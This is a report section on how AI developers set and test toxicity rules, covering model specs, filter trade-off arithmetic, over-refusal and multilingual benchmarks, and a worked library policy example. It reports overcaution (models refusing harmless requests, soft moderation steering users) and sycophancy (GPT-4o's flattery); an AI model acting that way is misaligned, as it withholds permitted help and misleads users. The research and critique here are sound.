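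OpenAI has kept the structure behind its toxicity rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the most basic commitments unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. He noticed that OpenAI's explanation of the root level now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws". This could make national law more important, but it doesn't settle which country's law applies when a user in one country asks for a text about another.

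The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec also adds a default about following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This default is sensible for deciding how formal a letter should be, but much less helpful when people disagree about the norm itself. If a user in a conservative town asks for a toast to two grooms, the relevant norms might be those of the town, the couple or their guests. The request is probably the best guide, since the couple's guests will hear the toast.

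Another change offers some protection against models that tell each community what it wants to hear. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one just because they would probably like it. The older chatbots in Vicsek and colleagues' experiment offered less support for gay people when the user was religious. Under the new guidance, a user's faith alone would be a poor reason to do this. The model can still use memories and past conversations to work out what someone wants, so in practice it may be hard to distinguish understanding users from flattering them.

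Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they are little help with difficult cases. Some older examples on hate have the same problem, such as a request to put Christians into camps, which hardly anyone would find hard to judge. A mild joke about a doctrine, or an insult that only people in one country recognise, would be a more useful example.

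### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. It relies on Claude's good values and judgement more than on detailed rules. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as those on weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, but none on hate speech.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids hateful and discriminatory uses, and under its constitution, Claude should weigh harm to others against benefits such as education and creative expression. One method is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Most people who ask what an antisemitic slogan means are probably students or curious readers, so Claude should explain it. People who ask for 50 catchier versions are a different group, and Claude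 should decline even though a few of them may be novelists.

Deployers and users can change many of Claude's defaults, for instance by asking for crude language or brutal feedback. But a deployer can't direct Claude to demean its users in ways those users wouldn't want. The target's consent matters, much as it does in OpenAI's rule on roasts.

When value systems disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, without flattening the world's diversity. If a user asks for a toast for a gay wedding, some people will object if Claude writes one and others will object if it refuses. Claude has to decide whose objection is reasonable, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives it only general considerations for doing so.

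### Detailed rules or judgement?

Detailed rules have a clear advantage when norms vary, because people can see what the developer has decided. A user who thinks parents deserve the same protection as racial groups can point to the advert and dispute the decision. Rules also make mistakes easier to identify, as they do for Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive labels. If two copies of a model rely on judgement instead and treat the same insult differently, both answers might be defensible.

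OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which privately decides what people "really" want, or what future society should choose, takes away people's ability to choose for themselves. This matters for toxicity because a model with more freedom to judge may apply the mostly Western values it learned in training to more cases.

The main argument for judgement is that nobody can list every insult. A model that understands why demeaning people is wrong can recognise an insult about caste without finding caste on a list, and can tell a villain's dialogue from an endorsement. Anthropic also worries about how narrow rules generalise. If a developer trains a model to follow a rule even when the rule helps nobody, the model may learn to put protecting the company ahead of serving the person. A model that learned to refuse every text containing a slur might become evasive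 about racism in general.

We can learn little from the Oversight Board's results about which kind of document works better. GPT-5.2 treated permissive and restrictive places alike, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more requests about the restrictive ones. That difference might suggest that rules work better, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 before it published the current constitution, and Grok 4 Fast was perfectly even-handed with far thinner published rules.

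Both companies combine rules with judgement. OpenAI's rule against "gratuitous" abuse requires judgement, and Anthropic has some fixed prohibitions. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, since OpenAI still writes rules for action while Anthropic emphasises character. For toxicity, fixed rules seem best for attacks on protected groups, where users need to know that a deployer or a local majority can't remove their protection. Judgement seems better for quotation, fiction and coded insults, where any short rule will produce absurd results.

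### Do models follow their developers' documents?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their published rules describe. *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the Model Spec prohibits this.

*SpecEval* also introduced an automated way to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. It split the developers' documents into separate statements about behaviour, generated requests to test each statement, and used models to judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, compliance differed by up to 20% between developers.

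Unusually, the method uses a developer's own models to judge the answers. If a company's judge model finds that another of its models broke a rule, the company can't easily blame an outsider for misreading the rule. Either the model failed to follow it, or the wording is so unclear that two of the company's models interpret it differently. However, both models may miss the same things. If neither recognises an insult to the Badjao, the judge will mark the answer as compliant. The overall figures also cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how well models follow the rules on hate and abuse.

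OpenAI has since released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. For toxicity, such a test would be most informative if native speakers wrote the requests in their own languages and checked a sample of the verdicts. Without that check, the test could understate the harm, as GPT-4 did in Aakanksha and colleagues' experiment.

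## What does stricter filtering cost?

Making a filter stricter usually blocks many more harmless outputs than toxic ones. Early experiments also found that filtering did the most harm to text about minorities and text in minority dialects. Strict filtering may do less harm now, because the best current models refuse very few harmless requests, at least in their developers' own tests.

### The price of each extra catch

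Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, and 5,000 of them break the developer's toxicity policy. The developer can choose between two filters. The lenient one catches 80% of the toxic outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The strict one catches 95% and wrongly blocks 3%.

| Filter | Toxic outputs caught | Toxic outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,975 |
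| Strict | 4,750 | 250 | 29,850 |

The strict filter catches 750 more toxic outputs than the lenient one but also blocks 24,875 more harmless ones, or about 33 for each extra catch. A developer should choose the strict filter only if it believes that missing a toxic output is more than about 33 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The lenient filter is much easier to justify because it blocks only about 1.2 harmless outputs for each toxic one it catches.

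Whether the strict filter is worthwhile depends on how severe the outputs it catches are. Suppose the developer thinks a needlessly rude comment on an essay is 5 times as bad as a wrong block, and a set of taunts about a gay schoolmate is 200 times as bad. The strict filter would be worthwhile for the taunts but not for the rude comments. If the extra catches are a mixture of the two, about one in seven would have to be as bad as the taunts for the filter to be worthwhile.

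Toxicity scores don't measure severity, so a developer can't use them to tell how harmful the extra outputs blocked by a stricter filter are. It could find out by having people read a sample of those outputs. It could also set a separate threshold for each kind of toxicity, and be strict about dehumanising language but lenient about swearing.

Wrongly blocking a request also does more harm in some cases than in others. Someone who is refused a joke can ask for a different one, but a moderator who can't get a threat translated may miss a real danger.

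Strictness also gets more expensive as toxic outputs become rarer. If p is the share of outputs that are toxic, then for these two filters

wrong blocks per extra catch = (0.03 − 0.005) / (0.95 − 0.80) × (1 − p) / p

This gives 33 when p is 0.5%, about 3 for a role-play app where 5% of outputs are toxic, and about 333 for a tutoring service where only 0.05% are. The same filter can therefore make sense for one deployer and not another. A developer whose model has improved should also check whether it still needs the strict filter.

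A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless outputs that strict filtering blocks. The strict filter flags 34,600 outputs, which may be few enough for a slower, more accurate model to check. If this model released 80% of the harmless outputs and 2% of the toxic ones, the two together would catch 4,655 toxic outputs and block 5,970 harmless ones. Compared with the lenient filter alone, they would block about 1.5 more harmless outputs for each extra toxic one caught, instead of the 33 blocked by the strict filter without a second check. The second check only works if the two models make different mistakes.

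### Who bears the cost?

The rate of wrong blocks can be much higher for some people than the 3% average. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless outputs mention a minority, and the strict filter blocks 12% of them. Those 6,000 outputs would make up a fifth of the wrong blocks, although only a twentieth of the harmless outputs mention a minority. The filter would block about 2.5% of the other harmless outputs.

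In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar imbalance when they filtered a model's training data. They trained one model on a large collection of web pages and others on the same collection without the pages that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest filter removed every page with a score above 0.05, which was 78% of the collection.

Filtering reduced toxicity by the usual measure, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores as toxic. For non-toxic prompts, that chance fell from 44% to 17%, and to 1% when a separate classifier also screened the outputs. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic.

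But the most strictly filtered model was worse at predicting text, with about the same loss (prediction error) as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the loss more for text about actresses than for text about actors, although the model had predicted both equally well without filtering. The loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English (English closer to that of white Americans). Some of the increase in loss may come from training on fewer pages. A comparison with a model trained on randomly thinned data would have tested this.

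Human raters found little difference in how grammatical or coherent the outputs were, so an ordinary quality check could have missed the problem. Loss can miss it too. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's outputs always lets through at least a share ε of them, the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses. For a text of 100 tokens, the limit is −ln(0.01)/100 ≈ 0.05, which is a small increase even though nearly all such text has disappeared.

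The team also found that, after strong filtering, human raters judged most of the outputs still scoring above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. In the version with the strictest training filter, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Even stricter filtering would probably have removed a good deal of harmless text about gay people.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with four methods of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The study compared tweets in African American English with equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, so differences in subject matter can't easily explain the results.

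One detoxification method roughly doubled the model's perplexity (another measure of prediction error) on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers applied another method at increasing strengths. The model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

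Crowd workers also noticed the difference when Xu and colleagues asked them to compare continuations of 100 tweets. The detoxified models were more likely to go off topic if the tweet was in African American English, so a speaker of that dialect might have to write differently to get a useful answer. The researchers attribute this to biased training labels. Raters misread the dialect, and because many toxic comments mention minorities, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

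These were small models that could only continue a text, and developers now have better methods. In 2026, Dan and colleagues listed suppression of dialect and identity-related text as a persistent problem, but there is much less direct evidence about the strongest current models. Recent tests mostly measure refusals, so they could miss a model that never refuses but writes worse answers to people who use a minority dialect.

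### How researchers test for over-refusal

Two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, established the usual method for measuring over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. They give a model harmless requests that look unsafe, along with requests that really are unsafe. For toxicity, a pair might be "Why did propagandists call people parasites?" and "Write a speech calling immigrants parasites." A model that reacts only to the word "parasites" will refuse both. The tests include unsafe requests because a model could get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything.

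According to *PowerBench* (2026), which studies how refusals vary between comparable requests, models differed widely in both tests, and those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. So the trade-off applies to a model's own refusals as well as to separate filters.

Scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. *PowerBench* counts answers that decline, are vague or off-topic, or steer the user towards a different goal. A test that counts only outright refusals would miss some of these. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), in *That Violates My Policies*, tested eight models on contentious social and political issues and found that outright refusals had become rare. But they found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model gives arguments against the position the user asked it to support. Most of the models were more willing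 to write abstract arguments than social media posts.

What counts as over-refusal depends on the developer's own policy, so a developer can report almost none and still refuse many requests that its users consider harmless.

### Scores for recent models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, gives results for both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic tested several models with and without the standing instructions they receive on Claude.ai, its consumer service. The last column of the table applies the filter arithmetic to the effect of those instructions, assuming 1,000,000 sensitive requests, of which 5,000 are harmful.

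| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: alone / Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: alone / Claude.ai | Extra wrong refusals per extra harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% | About 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% | About 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% | About 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% | About 75 |

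The instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The increase in refusals varied a lot between models, and models that refused more were not always safer. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was safer than Sonnet 5 and refused less than a quarter as many harmless requests.

The last column is only a rough guide. Most real requests aren't about sensitive subjects, so real users would probably see fewer wrong refusals than it suggests. The 16 policy areas also go well beyond toxicity. For example, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests when tested alone, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. A score of 0% may mean that the harmless requests were too easy. Anthropic also ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its products, and those safeguards could block more requests.

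OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations in which earlier models did badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones. Astra is also less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental warnings, which a test of outright refusals would not detect.

Smaller models can refuse many more harmless requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, using harmless requests from OR-Bench. In French, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of the requests on sexual topics. When the researchers added an opening that referred to a supreme court, it refused 56%. Courts have good reasons to discuss sexual offences, so the opening should have made the model more willing to help. The newer Gemma 4 E4B went from 3% to only 6%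 on the same requests, and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the opening.

### Are harmless requests refused more in some languages?

Refusal rates differ between languages, but the pattern depends on the model. In the legal study, the supreme-court opening had a much weaker effect on the model Apertus in German than in French. The researchers checked Apertus's German answers by hand and confirmed that it had complied. *PowerBench* also found that the languages with the fewest refusals vary by model. On average, the 22 models it tested refused requests in Chinese about as often as they refused requests across all eight languages.

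*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful text without the hate, a task that a moderator or teacher might reasonably set. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Sentence length did not explain the difference, but the paper suggests that slang, idioms or cultural references might. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, which are now old.

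A model can have few wrong refusals because it misses toxic text, as with the classifiers that Sabadin and colleagues tested. The same paper suggests this explanation for Chinese. The gap in refusals between English and languages with less training data can be very large. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four older open models 100 prompts in English and Somali. They refused 83–100% of the English prompts but only 5–60% of the Somali ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused all the English prompts and 7% of the Somali ones. The developers probably wanted their models to refuse most of these prompts, so Somali speakers were getting less protection rather than better service.

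Pooled results can hide such gaps. Anthropic's results combine seven languages, including Arabic and Russian. If each language had the same number of harmless requests, an average refusal rate of 0.34% could mean 2.4% in one language and zero in the other six.

### Answering part of a request

A developer can also reduce the downsides of strict filtering by giving users something better than a refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training aims to do this. It replaced a method that trained models either to accept or to refuse each request.

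Yuan and colleagues show why a yes-or-no decision can work badly, using two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier o3 model fully answered the request written in neutral, technical language but refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. The refusal didn't keep the information from users, because they could get it by rewording the request.

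To test the new method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests. On clearly malicious ones it was about as safe as the other version, but its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because they offered warnings, relevant information and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

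The method also made failures less serious. In a separate test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

People seem to prefer safe-completion answers. Yuan and colleagues asked human reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 real requests without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time. The rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the others. They also tended to prefer the safe-completion model when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

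This is only indirect evidence of how users react to a refusal, because the reviewers were judging answers to other people's requests. A student who is refused help with their own essay on racism may be more annoyed than a paid reviewer. All the requests in the human comparison concerned illicit behaviour, so the preference might not hold for requests involving insults and hate.

Partial answers also work less well for toxic text than for dangerous instructions. A model can explain how fireworks work and leave out the quantities, but it can't usefully write half an insult. It can sometimes separate the legitimate part of a request from the toxic part, for example by arguing for lower immigration without suggesting that a whole people is inferior. But toning down a bigoted character in a novel may ruin the scene. The model should at least tell the novelist what it changed, since an unexplained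 rewrite may be harder to notice than a refusal.

The reward r = h × s can also favour mildly toxic answers. Suppose an answer does exactly what the user wants but contains a mild insult, with h = 1 and s = 0.7. It scores 0.7, more than the 0.6 for a refusal with a good alternative in the earlier example. That may be right for a roast, but not for an insult to someone else. By choosing how much a mild violation lowers s, the developer decides how much toxicity it will accept in exchange for helpfulness, much as it does when choosing a filter's threshold.

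### When is strictness worth the cost?

Protecting children is a good reason for strict filtering, since they may find it harder to shrug off an insult from a chatbot. Limits that apply only to children also leave most adults unaffected. OpenAI trains Astra to follow stricter rules when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI's tests for these users cover sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, but not insults or hate. A developer could add those, but it would have to watch for adults wrongly predicted to be minors and for strict filters that block a history lesson or a gay teenager's question about slurs at school.

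Harassment is another good reason to filter strictly, because its harm can fall heavily on a few people. The 750 extra toxic outputs that the strict filter catches might all be taunts about 25 schoolchildren, 30 for each child. The 24,875 extra wrong blocks might each affect a different user, who rewrites the request and moves on. Many people would say that no number of small annoyances justifies letting a child be tormented. On that view, the ratio of 33 extra wrong blocks to each extra toxic output caught isn't enough to decide whether the strict filter is worth using.

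But a filter can also wrongly block the same people repeatedly. Someone who writes in African American English, or who runs a support group for gay teenagers, could have harmless text blocked every day. A fair comparison should consider the people worst affected by wrong blocks and those worst affected by missed toxic content, as well as the totals.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to filter strictly that may not match their users' interests. Suppose one missed toxic output in 10,000 leads to a legal bill of $500,000, so that the average miss costs the company $50. If a wrong block costs it $1 in lost business, a stricter filter saves money as long as it adds fewer than 50 wrong blocks for each miss it prevents. This calculation leaves out the harm to users whose content is wrongly blocked. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think strict defamation law has already had a similar effect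 in South Korea, where they say it has curtailed online speech, including AI-generated content.

Very severe harms can justify a high rate of false positives, especially if users still get an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made its safeguards for areas such as cybersecurity strict enough to catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Users in those sessions got an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

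A toxicity filter could similarly have the model rewrite a flagged output. If an unnecessary rewrite bothered users a tenth as much as a wrong block, the strict filter would be worthwhile once a missed toxic output was about 3.3 times as bad as a wrong block, instead of 33 times.

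## How can an organisation write, test and revise its policy?

An organisation should write down its rules, check that different people interpret them the same way, test them separately in every language, and record each change. Suppose a library service has branches in India, Kenya, Singapore and Thailand and wants an assistant that works in English, Hindi, Malay, Swahili and Thai. (The service and its test results are invented.) The assistant helps people find books, do homework, translate letters and write stories. Another company trained the underlying model, so the library can add rules and change some of the developer's defaults, but it can't remove the developer's fixed rules.

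### Purpose and severity

The library first states the assistant's purpose and audience, because many later decisions depend on them. Anyone can use the assistant, including children, and it can't check their ages. That is a good reason to avoid swearing by default. But libraries also give people access to books that contain hateful language, and an assistant that refused to discuss those books would not be doing its job.

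Next, the library ranks toxic outputs by severity. Threats and dehumanising language are at level 4, the most severe. Slurs, demeaning claims about a protected group and taunts about a private person are at level 3. Ordinary rudeness is at level 2 and swearing is at level 1. The levels determine how many acceptable outputs the library is willing to block by mistake to catch one more toxic one, and which flagged outputs its staff read first. Jiang and colleagues found that countries disagree about which harms are worst, so staff in all four countries should rank the same examples before the managers settle the order.

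### A standard list as a starting point

The library can borrow some of its definitions. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, defamation, privacy, sexual content and hate. A response counts as hate if it demeans or dehumanises people for their "sensitive, personal characteristics". The benchmark allows responses that demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record. It also allows characters in a story to say things that the assistant may not say itself, and makes an exception for educational and documentary contexts.

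The benchmark could also help the library choose a model. It has 1,000 confidential test prompts for each hazard and grades systems on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The library should look at the result for hate, because the overall grade also reflects hazards such as weapons and copyright. Version 1.0 tests only single requests in English and treats every country alike. Ghosh and colleagues present the standard as a minimum and expect some providers to be stricter.

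The library needs to be stricter than this definition about insults to individuals. Calling a student's essay "lazy drivel" isn't hate under the definition, and neither are taunts about a schoolmate's clothes. The library also needs its own list of protected characteristics, because the definition doesn't specify them.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) is a good source for that list. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, asked experts from nine Asian countries which kinds of bias mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts put caste first, followed by religion and gender. Singapore's experts chose race, religion and social class, and Thailand's chose national identity, social class and region. The library therefore adds caste, region and social class to the usual characteristics. The exercise didn't cover Kenya, so the library asks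 its Kenyan staff, who add ethnic group and language.

One of IMDA's examples also shows a problem with exempting insults about people's jobs. A user wrote in Hindi that a man called Samar was very dirty and asked for six jobs he might have. The model's suggestions included refuse collector and sewer cleaner. In India, people associate such work with the lowest castes, so an insult about someone's job can be an insult about caste. The library decides to treat stand-ins for a characteristic, such as these jobs, like the characteristic itself.

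### The common floor and the local rules

The protected characteristics belong in the common floor, which applies in all four countries. A caste insult can hurt a student in Singapore as much as one in Chennai. Anyone who proposes a local rule has to give a reason, and the managers record their decision.

| Proposed local rule | Where it would apply | Reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mock the king, queen or heir | Branches in Thailand | Thai law punishes it, and users or staff could face prosecution | Accept, and tell users about the legal reason |
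| Treat *madoadoa* as dehumanising when it refers to people | Conversations in Swahili | The word means "spots" but has also been used against ethnic outsiders in Kenya | Accept |
| Don't swear, even on request | Computers in children's rooms | Most users there are children | Accept |
| Don't write toasts for gay weddings | One country | Many local users would object | Reject, because the toast demeans nobody |

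The Thai rule depends on the branch, not the language, so a Thai speaker in Singapore can still ask for a satire. The Swahili rule depends on the language because it concerns what a word means. It helps staff and software apply the library's existing standard against dehumanising people.

### What happens in each context

The library then decides how the assistant should respond to each kind of content in each context. "Insult" here means the user wants to direct the text at real people.

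| Content | Insult | Quotation | Fiction | Translation | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and dehumanising language (level 4) | Decline and offer a peaceful way to raise the complaint | Quote briefly, with the source and an explanation | Allow in a scene, but write no usable leaflet or speech | Translate plainly so the user can understand it | Explain how it works without writing new propaganda |
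| Slurs and demeaning claims about a group (level 3) | Decline and offer to criticise a policy or practice | Quote if the wording matters | Allow if it suits the character | Translate and explain how offensive the word is | Explain its meaning, its history and who uses it |
| Taunts about a private person (level 3) | Decline and offer a firm, civil message | Quote only what the user supplies | Allow for invented people | Translate | Discuss bullying and how to respond |
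| Ordinary rudeness (level 2) | Allow jokes about the user on request | Quote | Allow | Keep the tone | Explain |
| Swearing (level 1) | Avoid unless the user asks | Quote | Allow | Keep the tone | Explain |

The translation column differs from OpenAI's rule, which lets a model correct the grammar of hateful text that the user supplies. The library will translate a racist leaflet for someone who wants to understand it, but won't improve its writing.

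The library may be unable to carry out some cells, for example if the underlying model refuses to write a bigot's dialogue. It should therefore test every cell before promising users anything.

### Testing the draft on people

Before any software applies the draft, two staff members from each country read the same 160 outputs. For each output, they answer separately whether the draft allows it and whether the draft should allow it. These questions correspond respectively to Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive and descriptive labelling.

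Suppose the eight readers disagree about whether the draft allows 30 of the outputs. They reread those outputs and find that six disagreements were careless mistakes and the other 24 came from unclear wording. For example, the draft forbids demeaning people for their "background", and half the readers think this covers an insult about people from Bihar, an Indian state. The library replaces "background" with a list that includes region of origin, and the readers now agree.

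For another 11 outputs, everyone agrees about what the draft allows, but some readers think the draft is wrong. For example, it allows a joke about reincarnation because it allows jokes about doctrines, and three readers think it shouldn't. Clearer wording can't settle this. Replacing the rule with "be respectful of religion" might end the argument, but each reader would apply the phrase differently. The managers have to decide, and they continue to allow the joke because it mocks an idea and not the people who believe it. They also record the three objections and ask a lawyer in each country whether the decision creates legal risks.

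A conflict of values can look like a problem of wording, because people tend to read an unclear rule in the way they prefer. Managers can check for this by showing readers a clearer version. If the readers stop arguing about what the rule means and start arguing about whether it is right, the managers need to decide what the rule should be instead of rewording it again.

The readers then apply the new draft to different outputs. They have already discussed the old ones, so agreement on those would prove little.

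### The finished text

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy to be applied by software include instructions, definitions, criteria, and short examples of content that breaks the policy and content that doesn't. It advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person, especially where regions or languages differ. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) work best. The library's text follows most of this advice.

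> **Library assistant toxicity policy, version 1.0, 1 December 2026**
>
> **Purpose.** The assistant helps people find, understand and write texts. Some users are children.
>
> **Rule 1.** Do not threaten, dehumanise or demean people for their race, ethnic group, caste, nationality, region of origin, language, migrant status, religion or lack of one, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age or social class. This also applies to stand-ins for these traits, such as a job linked to a caste.
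>
> **Rule 2.** Do not write taunts about a real private person. Users may ask for jokes about themselves.
>
> **Rule 3.** Rules 1 and 2 allow quotation, translation and explanation of toxic text, and toxic lines for a character in a story. They do not allow the assistant to write or improve a toxic leaflet, speech or message that someone could use, even if the user calls it fiction.
>
> **Rule 4.** Users may ask for criticism or mockery of ideas, doctrines, institutions and public officials.
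>
> **Rule 5.** Swear only if the user asks or the text requires it.
>
> **Rule 6 (Thailand only).** Do not mock or insult the king, queen or heir. Tell the user that Thai law is the reason. Answer factual questions. This rule overrides rules 3 and 4.
>
> **Conflicts.** The lower-numbered rule applies unless a rule says otherwise. If the answer is still unclear, help with the harmless part and send the rest to a reviewer who speaks the language.
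>
> **Examples**
>
> - A toast for two grooms: allowed.
> - A joke about reincarnation: allowed. A joke that its believers are stupid: forbidden by rule 1.
> - "Get the *madoadoa* out of this shirt": allowed. "Get the *madoadoa* out of our county": forbidden by rule 1.
> - Translating a threat the user has received: allowed.
> - Correcting the grammar of a leaflet that calls migrants vermin: forbidden by rule 3.
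> - Guessing which state a neighbour comes from because her cooking smells: forbidden by rule 1.

The last example comes from Singapore's exercise, in which a model answered such a question in Hindi with "Uttar Pradesh".

### Classifiers that read the policy

The library also needs a filter to check the assistant's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained on labelled texts has to infer the policy from the labels, so a new rule usually requires new labels and more training.

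With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator instead gives a language model a written policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The library can therefore change the Thai rule by editing a sentence. Anyone can download and run the model, which comes in a smaller (20b) and a larger (120b) version. OpenAI first developed the method for internal use, training a model on labelling tasks and rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar classifier whose operators can narrow, widen or add rules, for example to meet regional requirements.

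This convenience comes with lower accuracy and speed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. On two public moderation datasets, their F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow, OpenAI suggests using a small, fast classifier to select which texts gpt-oss-safeguard checks.

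Zhao and colleagues found another weakness when they gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule for each request in their multilingual test. It wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests, despite a respectable F1 score of 0.85.

Exceptions make a written policy harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three written policies of increasing difficulty. The models had to name every rule that a conversation broke and no others. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that couldn't have appeared in its training data.

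These scores make the models look worse than they would on a simple yes-or-no verdict. The policies had about 20 rules on average. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in only

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

of cases. But the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% matters for the library, because a local rule written into a worldwide policy is an exception. It would be safer to give the classifier a separate text for each country. Branches in Thailand would get rule 6, and the classifier would never see it when checking answers in Kenya.

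The library must also choose a language for the policy. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages, including Swahili. They started with questions written by experts from six African countries, had GPT-5 write a policy for each, and used other models to write conversations that followed or broke it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Classifier | Everything in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
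|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DynaGuard (also reads a policy) | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| CultureGuard (fixed categories) | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 50 | 45 | 38 |

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the library should keep the policy in English, even for checking Swahili conversations, and publish translations for users. The larger version isn't worth its extra cost, since it did worse than the smaller one in all three conditions. The scores may partly reflect poor translation, because Abdullahi and colleagues used machine translation and had native speakers check only samples in four languages. OpenAI's own multilingual test measured general knowledge, not the ability to apply a policy, so it doesn't settle the question.

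Before changing a local rule, the library should run the old and new policies on the same texts and read every text whose verdict changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers in a similar way, by checking whether the verdict on the same image changes when the policy does. For example, a satirical poem about the Thai king should fail under the library's Thai policy and pass under its Kenyan one, while a factual question about the king should pass under both. The library should then run the same requests through the complete assistant, because the underlying model may refuse what the filter allows.

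### What Singapore's exercise found

Native speakers should write the test cases, and Singapore's exercise is a useful model. IMDA ran it in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. In the main event, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online later.

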